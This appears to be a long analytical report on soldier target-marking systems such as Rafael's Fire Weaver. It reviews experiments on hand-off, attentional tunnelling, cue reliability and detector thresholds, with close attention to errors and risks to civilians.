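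The US Army tried Fire Weaver at Fort Benning in early 2021, during its annual experiment with new infantry equipment. According to Munoz, in *US Army assesses AI-enabled sensor-to-shooter system*, the Army provided a platoon of soldiers and a team to assess the system. The soldiers had half a day's training. Rafael said afterwards that they had found and engaged targets much faster than they would have without the system, but published no times and nothing about wrong targets.

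The Army's public account is no more helpful. The organisers told Army Times (2021) that they had looked at 42 concepts that year. The promising ones they named included a suppressed machine gun, lighter ammunition and a resupply system, but not Fire Weaver. This doesn't show that Fire Weaver failed, because the article names only a few of the 42. The experimenters put their findings in an "insights report" that goes to Army units and equipment programmes. That report might contain the best outside evidence on Fire Weaver, but no public version appears to exist.

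Demonstrations also took place in Germany, as part of a study of how to build a live three-dimensional picture of the battlefield. Greece bought a system that uses Fire Weaver to assign targets to missile launchers, with 34 launchers, 17 sets of drones and about 350 missiles, for roughly €370 million. The project's manager told Valpolini (2023), in *DEFEA 2023*, that the system would cut the time from sensor to shooter from about 30 minutes to two or three. The purchase shows confidence in the software, but the missiles fly up to 32 kilometres from a ground launcher, so it doesn't show how the software serves a rifleman.

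Rafael's strongest evidence comes from an Israeli exercise in August 2018. Olanski told Valpolini that a battalion with 17 Fire Weaver devices had to retake a village from an opposing force. Three other battalions had done the same exercise with standard command equipment. The Fire Weaver battalion finished in a third of the time and completed three times as many sensor-to-shooter sequences. The opposing commander said he had beaten the other battalions by waiting for them to enter the village, but this time he had almost no forces left when he tried to attack.

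A difference that large is hard to dismiss, even when the manufacturer reports it. But only one battalion used the system, and it may have been better led or prepared than the other three. Olanski doesn't say whether it had more drones or other sensors, which would have helped it even without the software. He also doesn't say how many engagements were mistaken, and a battalion that completes three times as many sequences has more chances to make mistakes. No independent assessment that could settle these questions appears to be public.

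### How a mark can mislead

A hand-off can fail even when every soldier does his part correctly. An ordinary sight places a mark by calculating the soldier's position, the weapon's direction and the distance to the target. An error of one degree in direction moves a mark at 250 metres by more than four metres, enough to put it on the next window or the next man. The receiver's sight can add its own error when it draws the mark. Fire Weaver's model of the terrain may avoid much of this error, but it presumably works less well once shelling has changed the street.

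Delay matters most when the target is moving. In five seconds, a man walking at 1.4 metres a second covers seven metres, and a man running at four metres a second covers 20. If the mark is attached to a place rather than the person, it stays where the person was. The receiving soldier then sees a diamond over an empty doorway, or over someone else who has just stepped into it.

Old marks cause the same trouble for longer. A gunman fires from a window, a soldier marks the window and the gunman leaves. Ten minutes later a resident looks out. The mark was correct when it was made, but a comrade who has just turned that way cannot tell how old it is unless the display shows its age. If marks disappear after a fixed time, the soldier may lose one that still matters, but if they must be deleted by hand, someone has to remember to do it during a fight. A soldier whose radio has failed might also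 keep seeing a mark that everybody else has removed.

Duplicate marks can make soldiers miscount targets. If two soldiers see the same gunman from different sides and each marks him, with errors of a few metres, a third soldier sees two diamonds and may keep looking for a second gunman after the first is dead. Software could merge marks that lie close together, but it might also merge the marks for two men standing side by side. Several marks can also seem like stronger evidence than one. Three diamonds on a house could come from three soldiers who each saw a weapon, or from one who thought he saw a weapon and two who marked the house because he had marked it.

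The reason for a mark is especially easy to lose. On the radio, a soldier usually recognises who is speaking, hears how sure the speaker sounds and can ask what he saw. Fire Weaver preserves some of this information. Munoz reports that it distinguishes possible targets, civilian locations, friendly forces and enemy positions. But an "enemy" symbol shows somebody's conclusion, not the observation behind it, which might have been a muzzle flash or a man with a shovel. The Rafael representative credited the five-second sequence to cutting out voice radio, but a radio conversation is also where a soldier would normally ask whether the speaker was sure.

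Rafael tries to prevent overload by sending each operator only the information he needs, which should leave fewer symbols in his sight. But he can't tell if the software has left something out, such as a civilian location it classified as irrelevant to him.

Such failures are foreseeable but hard to quantify. Levesque and colleagues set sensor error and network delay to zero throughout their trial. They expected both to make hand-off less useful, but left it to later work to establish how much error or delay soldiers could tolerate.

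### Eight soldiers and 64 missions

Their trial is still unusually informative because it compared the same soldiers with and without hand-off. Levesque and colleagues worked for the Canadian and Dutch defence research organisations, which wanted to know what such technology might do for riflemen in the following 10 to 15 years. They expected it to make the section more effective and reduce stress, but also to increase mental work.

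Thirteen Canadian infantrymen took part. Eight formed a section of a commander, a second in command and six riflemen. Four played the enemy or civilians, and a lieutenant directed them. Everyone sat at a desktop computer running Virtual Battlespace 2, a military training simulator, and used a keyboard to move and mark targets. The eight in the section wore headsets with an open voice channel in every mission, so the trial compared speech alone with speech plus marks and did not test whether marks could replace speech.

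The section carried out 64 missions of four kinds, all by day in clear weather. Two kinds were town patrols of about 15 minutes among some 300 simulated civilians, one with no enemy and the other with an enemy who shot badly. The other two were attacks of about ten minutes with far fewer civilians, one against an enemy who shot badly and the other against one who shot accurately. The section did each kind eight times with hand-off and eight times without, in random order.

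The researchers measured combat effectiveness by the number of casualties in the section and by the enemy's "lifetime", the time from an enemy's first shot until the section put him out of action. Shorter lifetimes should mean shorter fights and fewer losses. The paper says in one place that patrols faced four enemies and in another that they faced two. The analysis must have used two, because the missions add up to the 80 lifetimes reported for each condition only with that number.

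Neither measure covers civilians hit, which matter a great deal for supervision. The paper gives no count of them, although the simulator logged where every shot came from and where it landed. A section that shot faster by checking less would have scored better on enemy lifetimes.

### Casualties and enemy lifetimes

The section took 15 casualties in eight attacks without hand-off and 17 in eight attacks with it. The enemy could cause casualties only in those 16 missions, and the researchers limited how deadly the enemy was to keep losses realistic. Each mission ended with one, two or three casualties, and 12 ended with exactly two. Casualty counts that varied so little were unlikely to reveal a modest benefit or harm from hand-off.

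For both outcomes, the researchers used a test that produces a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if hand-off had no effect. Researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Missions compared | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties, attack with accurate enemy | 16 | 0.71 |
| Enemy lifetime, patrol with inaccurate enemy | 16 | 0.34 |
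| Enemy lifetime, attack with inaccurate enemy | 16 | 0.33 |
| Enemy lifetime, attack with accurate enemy | 16 | 0.75 |
| Enemy lifetime, all three together | 48 | 0.68 |

None of these is close to 0.05. Levesque and colleagues suggest one reason that would also apply outside the simulator. The enemy was sometimes hard to find immediately in a crowded area, which let him shoot first, and soldiers cannot share a target that none of them has found. Hand-off could speed up the response to his first shot but could not prevent that shot.

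### Why the two analyses differ

The researchers then analysed the same enemy lifetimes with Bayesian statistics, and the result looks much more favourable to hand-off. If hand-off had any effect, there was an 87 per cent chance that it was beneficial. The most likely effect was to shorten enemy lifetimes by about 20 per cent. The ratio of lifetimes with hand-off to lifetimes without it had a 95 per cent chance of lying between 0.47 and 1.15.

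An enemy who would otherwise have kept shooting for 60 seconds would, on the best estimate, last 48. But the interval runs from about 28 seconds to 69, so it includes both a very large benefit and some harm. (The paper's discussion gives the upper end as a 12 per cent increase, but a ratio of 1.15 means 15 per cent.)

The significance test measures how surprising the data would be if hand-off had no effect, and they were not surprising. The Bayesian analysis assumes that hand-off has some effect and estimates which sizes of effect fit the data best. Because it rules out an effect of exactly zero from the start, the 87 per cent is the probability that hand-off helps if it has any effect, not the probability that it works. Before seeing any data, the analysis would have given benefit and harm a 50 per cent chance each, and the trial changed these to 87 and 13 per cent.

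The Bayesian analysis also assumed more than the significance test, which compared the two sets of lifetimes at their point of greatest difference without assuming that they followed any particular curve. That makes the test cautious and rather insensitive. For the Bayesian analysis, the researchers described the lifetimes with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, shape and scale. The best-fitting shapes were almost the same, at 0.65 without hand-off and 0.68 with it, so the researchers fixed the shape at 0.66 for both. The scales differed more, at 1.7 without hand-off and 1.3 with it. The average lifetime is the shape multiplied by the scale, and by that calculation it was about 20 per cent shorter with hand-off. With the shape fixed, all the data went towards estimating one difference, which made a modest change easier to detect.

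The assumption seems reasonable because the curves fitted well, but the two analyses disagree less than they appear to. A ratio of 1, which means no change, is well inside the Bayesian interval, and most people who require a p-value below 0.05 would find a 13 per cent chance of harm too high. Both results are consistent with the system helping a little and the trial being too small to show it.

The interval probably understates the uncertainty. The 80 enemy lifetimes in each condition came from only 24 missions, all fought by the same eight-man section. If the section handled one mission badly, all the enemies in it may have lived longer, so their lifetimes are not fully independent. Levesque and colleagues estimated that four times as much data would narrow the interval's width from 0.68 to about 0.30. But more missions with the same section would not show how a different section would perform.

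They also thought the 20 per cent was more likely too high than too low. Soldiers see and hear less of their surroundings in a first-person game than in the field, so any aid to finding things helps more. Every mark in the trial was also in exactly the right place at exactly the right time. In their conclusion, however, they wrote that hand-off is "most likely beneficial" and left out the condition that it has an effect at all, which makes the finding sound more certain than the analysis supports.

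### Who did the marking

The paper's own table puts the second in command's share of all use of the system at about half, though the paper reports over 70 per cent. He broadcast marks for an average of 23.7 seconds a mission and the commander for 0.3. Riflemen with the C7 rifle averaged 4.9 seconds each, and those with the C9 light machine gun 3.5. Adding these four figures gives the second in command 73 per cent, but that total counts only one rifleman with each weapon, and there were six riflemen in all.

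The leader was still by far the heaviest user. In an attack, he and three others stayed back to give covering fire while the other four assaulted, so he could see targets and had time to mark them. But the riflemen together did about as much marking as he did, so if an army trained only leaders to place marks carefully, roughly half the marks would come from soldiers without that training.

The corrected totals also show that the section used hand-off very little. All eight soldiers together broadcast marks for about 50 seconds in a typical mission of 10 to 15 minutes. Any effect on enemy lifetimes had to come from those 50 seconds, so a small result is less surprising. The trial also provides almost no evidence about a sight that is full of marks most of the time.

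The log could not show how much soldiers used the marks they received, because every mark appeared in every sight whether or not the soldier using it paid attention. The commander hardly marked anything but rated his own use of the system as high. Levesque and colleagues think he was following the fight through his soldiers' marks, which is plausible. If they are right, much of the system's use consisted of watching marks, which the log could not record, and this may also have caused much of the mental load.

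The paper is also inconsistent about what the marks were for. According to its results section, soldiers said they used the system more in attacks than on patrol for sharing targets, assigning them and marking reference points, but they did not report this difference for marking civilians. The discussion section includes marking civilians among the uses that were more common in attacks and omits reference points, but adds that soldiers other than the commander seldom marked civilians. The results section is probably more reliable, since it reports the statistical comparison directly. Either way, soldiers seem to have used hand-off mainly to point out targets to each other and only rarely to mark civilians.

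### A small sign of extra mental work

After each mission the soldiers filled in the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire. Hand-off, mission type and threat level had no detectable effect on the overall weighted score. Ratings of time pressure didn't change either. With eight people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. The questionnaire may also have been insensitive to workload, since overall scores were not detectably higher for a firefight than for a quiet patrol.

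The researchers calculated how much of each soldier's total workload came from mental demand, one of the six parts of the questionnaire. Under high threat, that share was 3 per cent higher with hand-off than without it, a statistically significant difference. The share was also 5.7 per cent higher in attacks than in patrols, a larger effect than that of hand-off.

Mental demand's share of the total can rise without any increase in mental work. If mental demand contributes 15 points to a total of 50, its share is 30 per cent. If the other demands then fall until the total is 45.5, its share rises to 33 per cent, although it still contributes 15 points. Hand-off may therefore have given soldiers more to think about, or it may have spared them some effort or frustration. Levesque and colleagues prefer the first explanation and write that there was evidence of a greater "cognitive burden". That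 goes somewhat beyond what a 3 per cent change in a share can show, especially as they had compared many measures.

The labels "high" and "low" threat also meant different things on patrol and in an attack. An enemy who shot badly counted as a high threat on patrol, where the alternative was no enemy, but as a low threat in an attack, where the alternative was an enemy who shot well.

The section's heart rate did not differ between missions with and without hand-off, but the soldiers breathed faster when they had the system. They were sitting at desks, so running and climbing can't explain this, but they may have talked more about the marks, and talking also changes breathing. The commander had a higher heart rate and breathed faster than the rest of his section, possibly because he had to follow everyone else's fight as well as his own.

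The soldiers liked hand-off and said it helped them locate targets and made them more effective, although the casualty figures did not show that it made them more effective. They also found the missions realistic and interesting, but somewhat easy, boring and tedious. A bored soldier at a keyboard has attention to spare for a flashing diamond, but the trial cannot show whether he would under real fire.

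### Taking the display off the weapon

The soldiers' one firm recommendation was to move hand-off from the rifle sight to a separate device worn on the head, because with the display on the weapon they had to aim at whatever they wanted to mark or look at. In a crowded street, this means pointing rifles at bystanders. A soldier would have to aim at a civilian before he could mark her as one for his comrades, which may be one reason the section so seldom marked civilians. The soldiers also worried about giving away their intentions, since an enemy who sees several rifles turn towards his window knows that they have found him.

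Rafael has since offered an alternative to the rifle sight. *Rafael outlines future infantry concept* (Lappin, April 2021) describes "smart" binoculars that connect an infantry soldier to Fire Weaver and highlight enemies, friendly troops and sensitive sites when he looks towards them. He can examine a marked house without threatening anyone in it, but he has to put the binoculars down and raise his rifle before he can shoot. The extra second or two is a drawback in an ambush, though it also gives him another chance to look.

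A headset, such as the US Army's IVAS, would leave the soldier's hands free and save him those seconds. But it would also keep the marks in front of his eyes while he crosses a road, talks to a resident or watches a different window. If a rifle sight or binoculars displayed the marks instead, he could lower the device to stop seeing them.

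## How a marked target changes what a soldier sees and misses

A mark that stays in a soldier's view helps him find what it marks, but he may then miss something unmarked nearby. Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling, which means staying fixed on one cue or display and missing other things that matter. A cue is any mark, sound or vibration that directs a soldier's attention to a place or object, such as a box around a figure or an arrow pointing left.

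Pilots facing a runway can miss an aircraft on it if their attention is on symbols displayed in front of it. A head-up display projects flight information onto a pilot's view of the outside world, so that he does not have to look down. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) describes an early NASA study in which pilots using one took longer to respond to an aircraft taxiing onto the runway, and two of the eight pilots never noticed it. The comparison was unclear because the head-up and head-down instruments also had different formats. Wickens and Long later used identical symbols in both places, and pilots still responded more slowly with the head-up display.

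### A tank, a mine and a nuclear device

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) looked for the same cost in a soldier's task. Eight Army personnel and eight civilians each sat in a small room whose walls showed still pictures of hilly terrain. They wore glasses that simulated a helmet display. On each trial they searched for a tank, a soldier or a land mine.

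When the target was a tank, an arrow in the display pointed towards it and became a lock-on mark once the tank came into view. Half the mines also had an arrow, but soldiers who were targets never did. The Canadian and Dutch hand-off trial had used much the same arrangement, with an arrow and a diamond, 17 years earlier.

One trial in ten also contained a nuclear device near a tank or a soldier. The researchers told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else. It stood out from the background more than the other targets did, but no arrow ever pointed to it.

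Searches typically took 5 to 15 seconds, and the arrow shortened them considerably. The mines allow the cleanest comparison because only some had an arrow. Participants found the marked mines much faster, but they found nearly all the mines, marked or not.

Participants reported the nuclear device 72 per cent of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier, but only 53 per cent when it was near a marked tank. Even when no arrow marked the nearby target, they missed more than a quarter of the devices, although these were conspicuous and had top priority. They found almost all the ordinary targets, which they expected to see.

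The gap of 19 percentage points partly reflects when people stopped looking. Each trial ended once the participant reported one object. Someone who followed the arrow to the tank could report it and finish, while someone looking for an unmarked soldier had to keep scanning and was more likely to come across the device. The comparison is also between tanks and soldiers, and a tank may be easier to spot even without an arrow.

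A cue can still do harm by leading a soldier to stop searching too early. Radiologists sometimes do this when software marks a suspicious area on a scan, and a soldier who has just found a gunman has a much stronger reason to stop.

The arrow sometimes seemed to help people find the device. Those who reported it near a marked tank were faster than those who reported it near an unmarked soldier, presumably because the arrow had already brought them to the right part of the wall. Military experience didn't remove the arrow's drawbacks. Army participants and civilians responded to the cues in much the same way, although the Army participants remembered the positions of targets better, often by tying them to features of the terrain.

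### Later experiments with cues that could be wrong

The arrow in the 1998 experiment never pointed to the wrong thing. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999), in *Target cuing in visual search*, studied further where a helmet display should put its cues, and later experiments made the cues unreliable. In Yeh and Wickens's *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were right either every time or 75 per cent of the time. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that people noticed more of the unexpected targets near a marked object when the cues were only partly reliable, apparently because the errors gave them a reason to keep looking around.

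Moving the cue from the helmet to a handheld display might also help by reducing clutter in the soldier's view, but then the soldier has to look down. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) ran two experiments on this choice in *Head Up versus Head Down*. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, by Warden, Wickens and colleagues, compares how soldiers did with the same two kinds of display when the cue was right 85 per cent of the time. An arrow in the headset helped more than the handheld display when the cue was right, and did more harm when the cue pointed to something that was not a target.

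### Where the saved seconds come from

A cue can shorten a search by reducing the number of objects a person has to inspect. If people check objects one at a time until they find the target, the average search time is a + nT/2, where n is the number of wrong objects, T is the time needed to inspect and reject each one, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The nT term is halved because people find the target, on average, after checking half the objects. An arrow that always points to the target reduces the total to a + T, since only one object needs inspecting.

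In an earlier experiment by Warden and colleagues, such a cue cut the search for an object in a room from 10 seconds to 5. They calculated that confirming the object and responding took 4.6 seconds with or without the cue. The cue shortened only the time spent looking for the object, from about 5.4 seconds to a third of a second.

Nearly all the remaining time therefore goes to that last step, and someone in a hurry can save more only by checking less. Some participants seem to have done this when Warden and colleagues tested 56 people in a room of 48 objects. For one group, the cue was wrong on 17 per cent of trials. The cue that helped most when it was right was also the one people most often followed without checking.

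A cue could also make people better at recognising what they look at. *Errors in visual search* explains how eye tracking can separate this effect from the effect on attention. A cue that directs attention should make people look at places they would otherwise have skipped, while one that improves recognition should reduce their mistakes about the things they do look at. Hulleman, Li and Wolfe (2025), in *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, tracked the eyes of 20 people searching for a letter T among Ls, and found mainly the effect on attention. Letters on a noisy background are very different from people in a street, but the result suggests that a box will draw a soldier's eyes to a figure without making it any clearer whether the person is holding a rifle or a shovel.

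### When a mark hints at whose side someone is on

Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, had 28 soldiers find and identify simulated people in an immersive virtual environment, by day and by night, with and without an automatic detector. The detector helped the soldiers find people, especially at night, and the soldiers told friend from enemy more accurately when the person was marked.

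The marks may have helped with identification because a soldier who finds someone sooner has longer to look at him. But the researchers also made some detectors more likely to mark enemies than friends, or the reverse, so a mark from one of those detectors was itself evidence about who someone was.

Suppose a village contains equal numbers of friendly and enemy soldiers, and a detector marks 90 per cent of the enemies and 60 per cent of the friends. Then 60 per cent of the marked people are enemies, and 80 per cent of the unmarked people are friends. A soldier who knew this could reasonably require less evidence before calling a marked person an enemy. Psychologists call the amount of evidence he requires his criterion, and they measure it separately from his sensitivity, which is how well he can tell friends from enemies.

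The soldiers shifted their criterion to match the detector's bias, but by less than the ideal amount, a common pattern known as "sluggish beta". Reiner and colleagues suggest that telling soldiers about a known bias may help them identify people. In the village, however, four in ten of the marked people are on the soldier's own side. How far he should lower his threshold depends on how much worse it is to kill one of them than to miss an enemy, so a smaller shift may be better.

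### Forty soldiers at a checkpoint

Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, tested target marks in a task where soldiers decided whether to shoot. Forty-one male active-duty soldiers with an average age of about 22 took part, and the researchers excluded one because of a data error.

Each soldier sat wearing a virtual reality headset and guarded an entry point. A uniformed figure walked towards him from about 50 or 100 metres away, with around ten civilians in view at any time. Before the figure crossed a red line, the soldier had to decide whether to shoot him as an enemy or let him pass as a friend. Only the figure's camouflage indicated which side he was on. The researchers had blended a friendly and an enemy pattern, with the correct one making up 100, 65 or 51 per cent.

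The soldier also had to watch the windows of nearby buildings and press a button when a civilian appeared in one. Some civilians appeared only while he was looking at the uniformed figure, which tested whether the figure was holding his attention.

Each soldier did 24 trials with a yellow box around the figure, 24 with a soft yellow glow around him and 24 with no aid, in an order that varied between soldiers. Each civilian in the street also had a one-in-three chance of being given the same mark by mistake, so three or four wrongly marked civilians were usually in view. The researchers had warned the soldiers that this could happen.

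The clarity of the camouflage affected the decisions much more than the aid did.

| Share of the correct pattern | Wrong decisions | Average distance at decision | Time to first look at the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.6% | 32.9 m | 0.68 s |
| 65% | 12.2% | 25 m | 0.74 s |
| 51% | 50% | 22 m | 0.86 s |

With the least clear camouflage, soldiers waited until the figure was closer and still did no better than guessing. Across all three levels of clarity, they shot 31 per cent of friendly figures and let through 15 per cent of enemies. They treated 58 per cent of figures as enemies, although only half were. This bias appeared when the pattern was unclear, but with pure camouflage they made more mistakes about enemies than about friends.

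Gardony and colleagues' figures show that soldiers judged friends both faster and more accurately when the camouflage was clear. They nevertheless interpret these results as a trade-off, in which soldiers judged friends faster but less accurately.

Neither the glow nor the box clearly changed the number of wrong decisions or helped soldiers look at the figure sooner. Soldiers decided when the figure was 27.7 metres away with no aid, 27.3 with the glow and 25 with the box. The researchers present this as a slight advantage for the glow over the box, but soldiers decided at about the same distance with the glow as with no aid, so the box may have slowed them a little.

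The soldiers also reported 87.5 per cent of the civilians in the windows, after an average of 1.33 seconds, with no notable difference between the aids. They reported 72 per cent even of the civilians they never looked at directly, apparently seeing them from the corner of the eye.

The results showed one small sign of tunnelling. With the glow, soldiers reported 90 per cent of the civilians who appeared at set times, but only 81 per cent of those who appeared while the soldiers were looking at the figure. Researchers had proposed softer marks partly to prevent tunnelling.

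The analysis left out 12 per cent of the trials, mainly because the soldier never looked at the figure or took more than five seconds to do so. The share of excluded trials was similar with and without the aids, so the marks probably did not cause or prevent these lapses. But a box might help drowsy or distracted soldiers most, and the main results provide little evidence about them.

### Why the box made so little difference

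In the 1998 experiment, people had to find camouflaged objects across three walls, which often took many seconds. Gardony's soldiers had to find one walking figure who always came from one of four places, and they usually looked at him in less than a second. A cue can only shorten the search, so it could save them little time. The box also looked the same around a friend and an enemy, so it didn't help the soldiers tell them apart by their camouflage. Reiner's detector could help with both finding and identifying people, because they were hard to find at night and a biased detector's marks carried information about who they were.

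The lack of tunnelling probably has more to do with what the soldiers had to notice. The nuclear device appeared on one trial in ten, and participants had no cue to its location. The civilian appeared on about 80 per cent of trials, in one of four known windows, and kept moving there. All four windows were within 31 degrees of the centre of view, whereas a threat in a real street may appear more than 60 degrees to the side. Gardony and colleagues accept that watching for the civilian may have become a predictable second task.

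The marks were also much less useful to follow. Yeh's participants saw one arrow, which was always right, while Gardony's soldiers typically saw four or five marks, only one of which was on the figure they had to judge. A yellow box is easy to see by itself but stands out less among several others, especially if the soldier has already found the person inside it. Gardony's soldiers also had a separate button for reporting the civilian, so they could do so without giving up on the figure, whereas one report ended the search in Yeh's experiment.

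Gardony's results are therefore compatible with the older ones. They show that soldiers can watch a few familiar windows while boxes appear around people in the street, but not whether the same soldiers would notice a gunman on a roof that nobody had told them to watch.

Tunnelling seems most likely when the target is hard to find, the marks are usually right and unmarked danger is rare. If so, better detection software could make tunnelling worse by giving soldiers less reason to look away from the marks. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this by exposing soldiers wearing a current headset to an unexpected threat.

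### Softer marks and visible uncertainty

A soft highlight marks a target with a blurred glow instead of a hard outline. In earlier laboratory work with still images, people searched better with soft highlights than with hard ones, but the glow did worse with moving figures in Gardony and colleagues' experiment. Several soldiers said it hurt their eyes, and they spent more time looking at the general surroundings. Frustration on the NASA-TLX questionnaire averaged about 45 out of 100 with the glow and 36 with no aid. No other part of the questionnaire differed between the aids.

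The cause may have been the grainy texture that the researchers added to the glow to imitate the limited resolution of real headsets. This texture may have flickered as the figure walked, and a smoother glow might work better. Soldiers who found the glow more frustrating also made more friend-or-enemy mistakes, but the link was modest and its direction is unclear, since struggling with a decision is also frustrating.

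Displaying the software's confidence looks more promising. Gardony and colleagues cite research on computer-aided detection in which doing so reduced tunnelling. A soldier who sees that the software is unsure has a reason to check the mark and keep searching elsewhere. But people often misread colour, brightness or blur as measures of probability. A fuzzy outline could mean that the software is unsure whether anything is there, that it is unsure what the object is, or that the person is far away.

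The researchers suggest keeping an ordinary box and showing uncertainty separately beside it, perhaps as a frequency such as "right 6 times in 10". That is hard to misunderstand if the soldier knows what counts as right. If the number covers only whether the system has correctly detected a person, he might read it as the chance that the person is an enemy. The number also takes time to read, and several of them would add to the clutter that the softer mark was supposed to reduce.

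### On the target or beside it

With a mark on the target, a soldier doesn't have to translate a direction or map position into a place in front of him. In Warden and colleagues' earlier experiment, an arrow pointing to an object in the room saved about 5 seconds, a small map saved 4 and a picture of the object saved 1. The picture helped least with finding the object, but it stayed in view, so people could compare it with what they had found. Soldiers face the same trade-off because they need help with both finding and identifying targets. A picture of one wanted man might help a patrol identify him, but no picture can show every possible enemy.

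The 1998 experiment also compared symbols that stayed lined up with the terrain to symbols fixed in one part of the display. People found more of the unexpected nuclear devices with the lined-up symbols, although the difference was statistically reliable only when the device was near an unmarked soldier. But the Army participants took 0.6 seconds longer to tell friend from enemy with the lined-up symbols, a delay the researchers could not fully explain. They had warned that a mark over a target might hide details needed to identify it. That is a good reason to draw a box around a person, as Gardony and colleagues did, and leave the hands and clothing visible.

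Putting too much information over the scene also makes the scene harder to read. In *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2025) showed 54 students a simple military-style map and a photograph of a landscape in a HoloLens 2 headset, with the map either on top of the photograph or next to it. Questions about the landscape were harder to answer when the map was on top, and more clutter in either picture made people slower and less accurate. The researchers think people give priority to whatever seems closer to them, which in a headset is the display.

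This comparison somewhat favored the separate map, because its edge touched the photograph and participants only had to shift their gaze. A soldier checking a phone on his chest has to lower his head and lose sight of the street. The results support clearing a soldier's view of anything he doesn't currently need, but they don't show that a phone would be safer than a headset.

Threats outside the soldier's view need a different kind of cue, since he can't see a box around them until he turns. Warden, Dawkins and Johnson (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing*, found that two cues together worked better than one, particularly for targets outside the field of view. Kelley, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Cueing While Visually Searching a 360 Degree Environment*, compared a flat wedge, a three-dimensional arrow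 and a "gaze line" with no cue. Each cue helped people search all around them, and the gaze line was particularly useful. These cues help people find what the software has already detected. A designer would still need to test whether a more effective cue makes people miss more of what the software hasn't detected.

Eye tracking might deal with tunnelling more directly. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), military mission commanders in a simulated drone command centre received cues that depended on where they were looking. Their performance improved, and they scanned their screens more efficiently. A soldier's headset could in principle remind him that he had not looked at the left side of the street for half a minute, even if the software had detected nothing there. But a reminder that helps a commander at a screen could be one more distraction for a soldier crossing a road.

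## Why soldiers over-trust some alerts and ignore others

A soldier who checks every mark in his sight will waste time on many false ones, but if he stops checking, he will eventually miss a real enemy. How much trust a mark deserves depends on how accurate the detector is and how many enemies are present. The soldier usually knows little about the detector and has to guess the number of enemies.

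### How a detector trades misses for false alarms

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a detector can tell two kinds of thing apart and how readily it gives an alert. When a detector judges whether a person is hostile, there are four possible outcomes. It can alert to a hostile person (a hit) or fail to do so (a miss), and it can alert to a harmless one (a false alarm) or correctly give no alert.

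Suppose the software scores everyone in view on how hostile they look. Hostile people mostly score higher, but some harmless people score high too, perhaps because they are carrying a shovel. The designer has to set the threshold above which the software gives an alert. A lower threshold catches more hostile people but also flags more harmless ones. As long as the two groups' scores overlap, every threshold will miss some hostile people, flag some harmless ones, or both.

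Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the curve. A detector that flags 90 per cent of hostile people and 5 per cent of others has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. Pure guessing gives a d′ of zero. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d′ the same, so a soldier who complains of too many false alarms may have a good detector with a badly chosen threshold.

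### Ten hostile people in a crowd of a thousand

If 1,000 people pass through a market and 10 of them are hostile, this detector flags 9 of the 10. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 990, which is about 50 people. Only 9 of roughly 59 flags are right, or about 15 per cent.

The detector has still judged 95 per cent of the crowd correctly, and its maker could truthfully advertise that figure. But a detector that never gave an alert would judge 99 per cent correctly, because nearly everyone in the market is harmless. If the first detector watched 1,000 people of whom 500 were hostile, about 95 per cent of its alerts would be correct. A soldier needs to know the chance that an alert is correct, and that chance depends on what share of the people around him are hostile, even when the detector stays the same.

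A different threshold would change that figure too. The table keeps d′ at 2.9 and the crowd at 10 hostile people in 1,000.

| Threshold | Hostile people flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 27% | 3.5% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| High | 64% | 0.5% | 56% |

The best choice depends on what each mistake costs. In the theory, the software should flag someone when the evidence favours "hostile" over "harmless" by more than this ratio:

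(harmless people ÷ hostile people) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

In the market the first term is 99, so the middle threshold makes sense if a miss is about 58 times as bad as a false alarm. That is reasonable if a false alarm leads only to a glance, but not if it leads to a bystander's death. A threshold that suits alerts meaning "look here" is therefore far too low for alerts meaning "shoot here", and a soldier can easily read a box in the sight as either.

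### When two detectors agree

A second detector can greatly raise the share of flags that are correct if its errors are independent of the first one's. For example, a thermal camera and a drone might each flag 90 per cent of hostile people and 5 per cent of others.

| Rule for giving an alert | Hostile people flagged, of 10 | Others flagged, of 990 | Flags that are right | Hostile people missed |
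|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 9 | 49.5 | 15% | 10% |
| Both must agree | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% | 19% |
| Either may alert | 9.9 | 96.5 | 9% | 1% |

Requiring both detectors to agree before alerting removes nearly all the false alarms, because detectors whose errors are unrelated rarely both flag the same person by mistake. But it nearly doubles the misses. Letting either detector trigger an alert reduces the misses and increases the false alarms, so that ten in eleven alerts are wrong.

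These gains shrink if the detectors share an error. If both tend to mistake a long tool for a rifle, the farmer wrongly flagged by the camera will probably be flagged by the drone as well. Suppose half of each detector's false alarms come from people like him, whom both always flag. Both would then flag about 25 harmless people instead of 2.5, and only about 24 per cent of their joint flags would be right. The soldier would still miss 19 per cent of hostile people. If the detectors made exactly the same mistakes, agreement would add nothing.

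Two products that use similar software, or learned from similar pictures, could easily make the same errors. A soldier who marks a house because a comrade has already marked it could just as easily repeat the comrade's error. Anyone who promotes a system by saying that several sensors agree should have tested how often those sensors are wrong together.

### Following an alert and trusting silence

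A soldier can depend on a detector by acting on its alerts, which researchers call "compliance", or by taking no precautions when there is no alert, which they call "reliance". Automation bias is too much of either, when people trust a machine's suggestion, or the lack of one, without enough checking. The opposite failure is the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to alerts after too many false ones.

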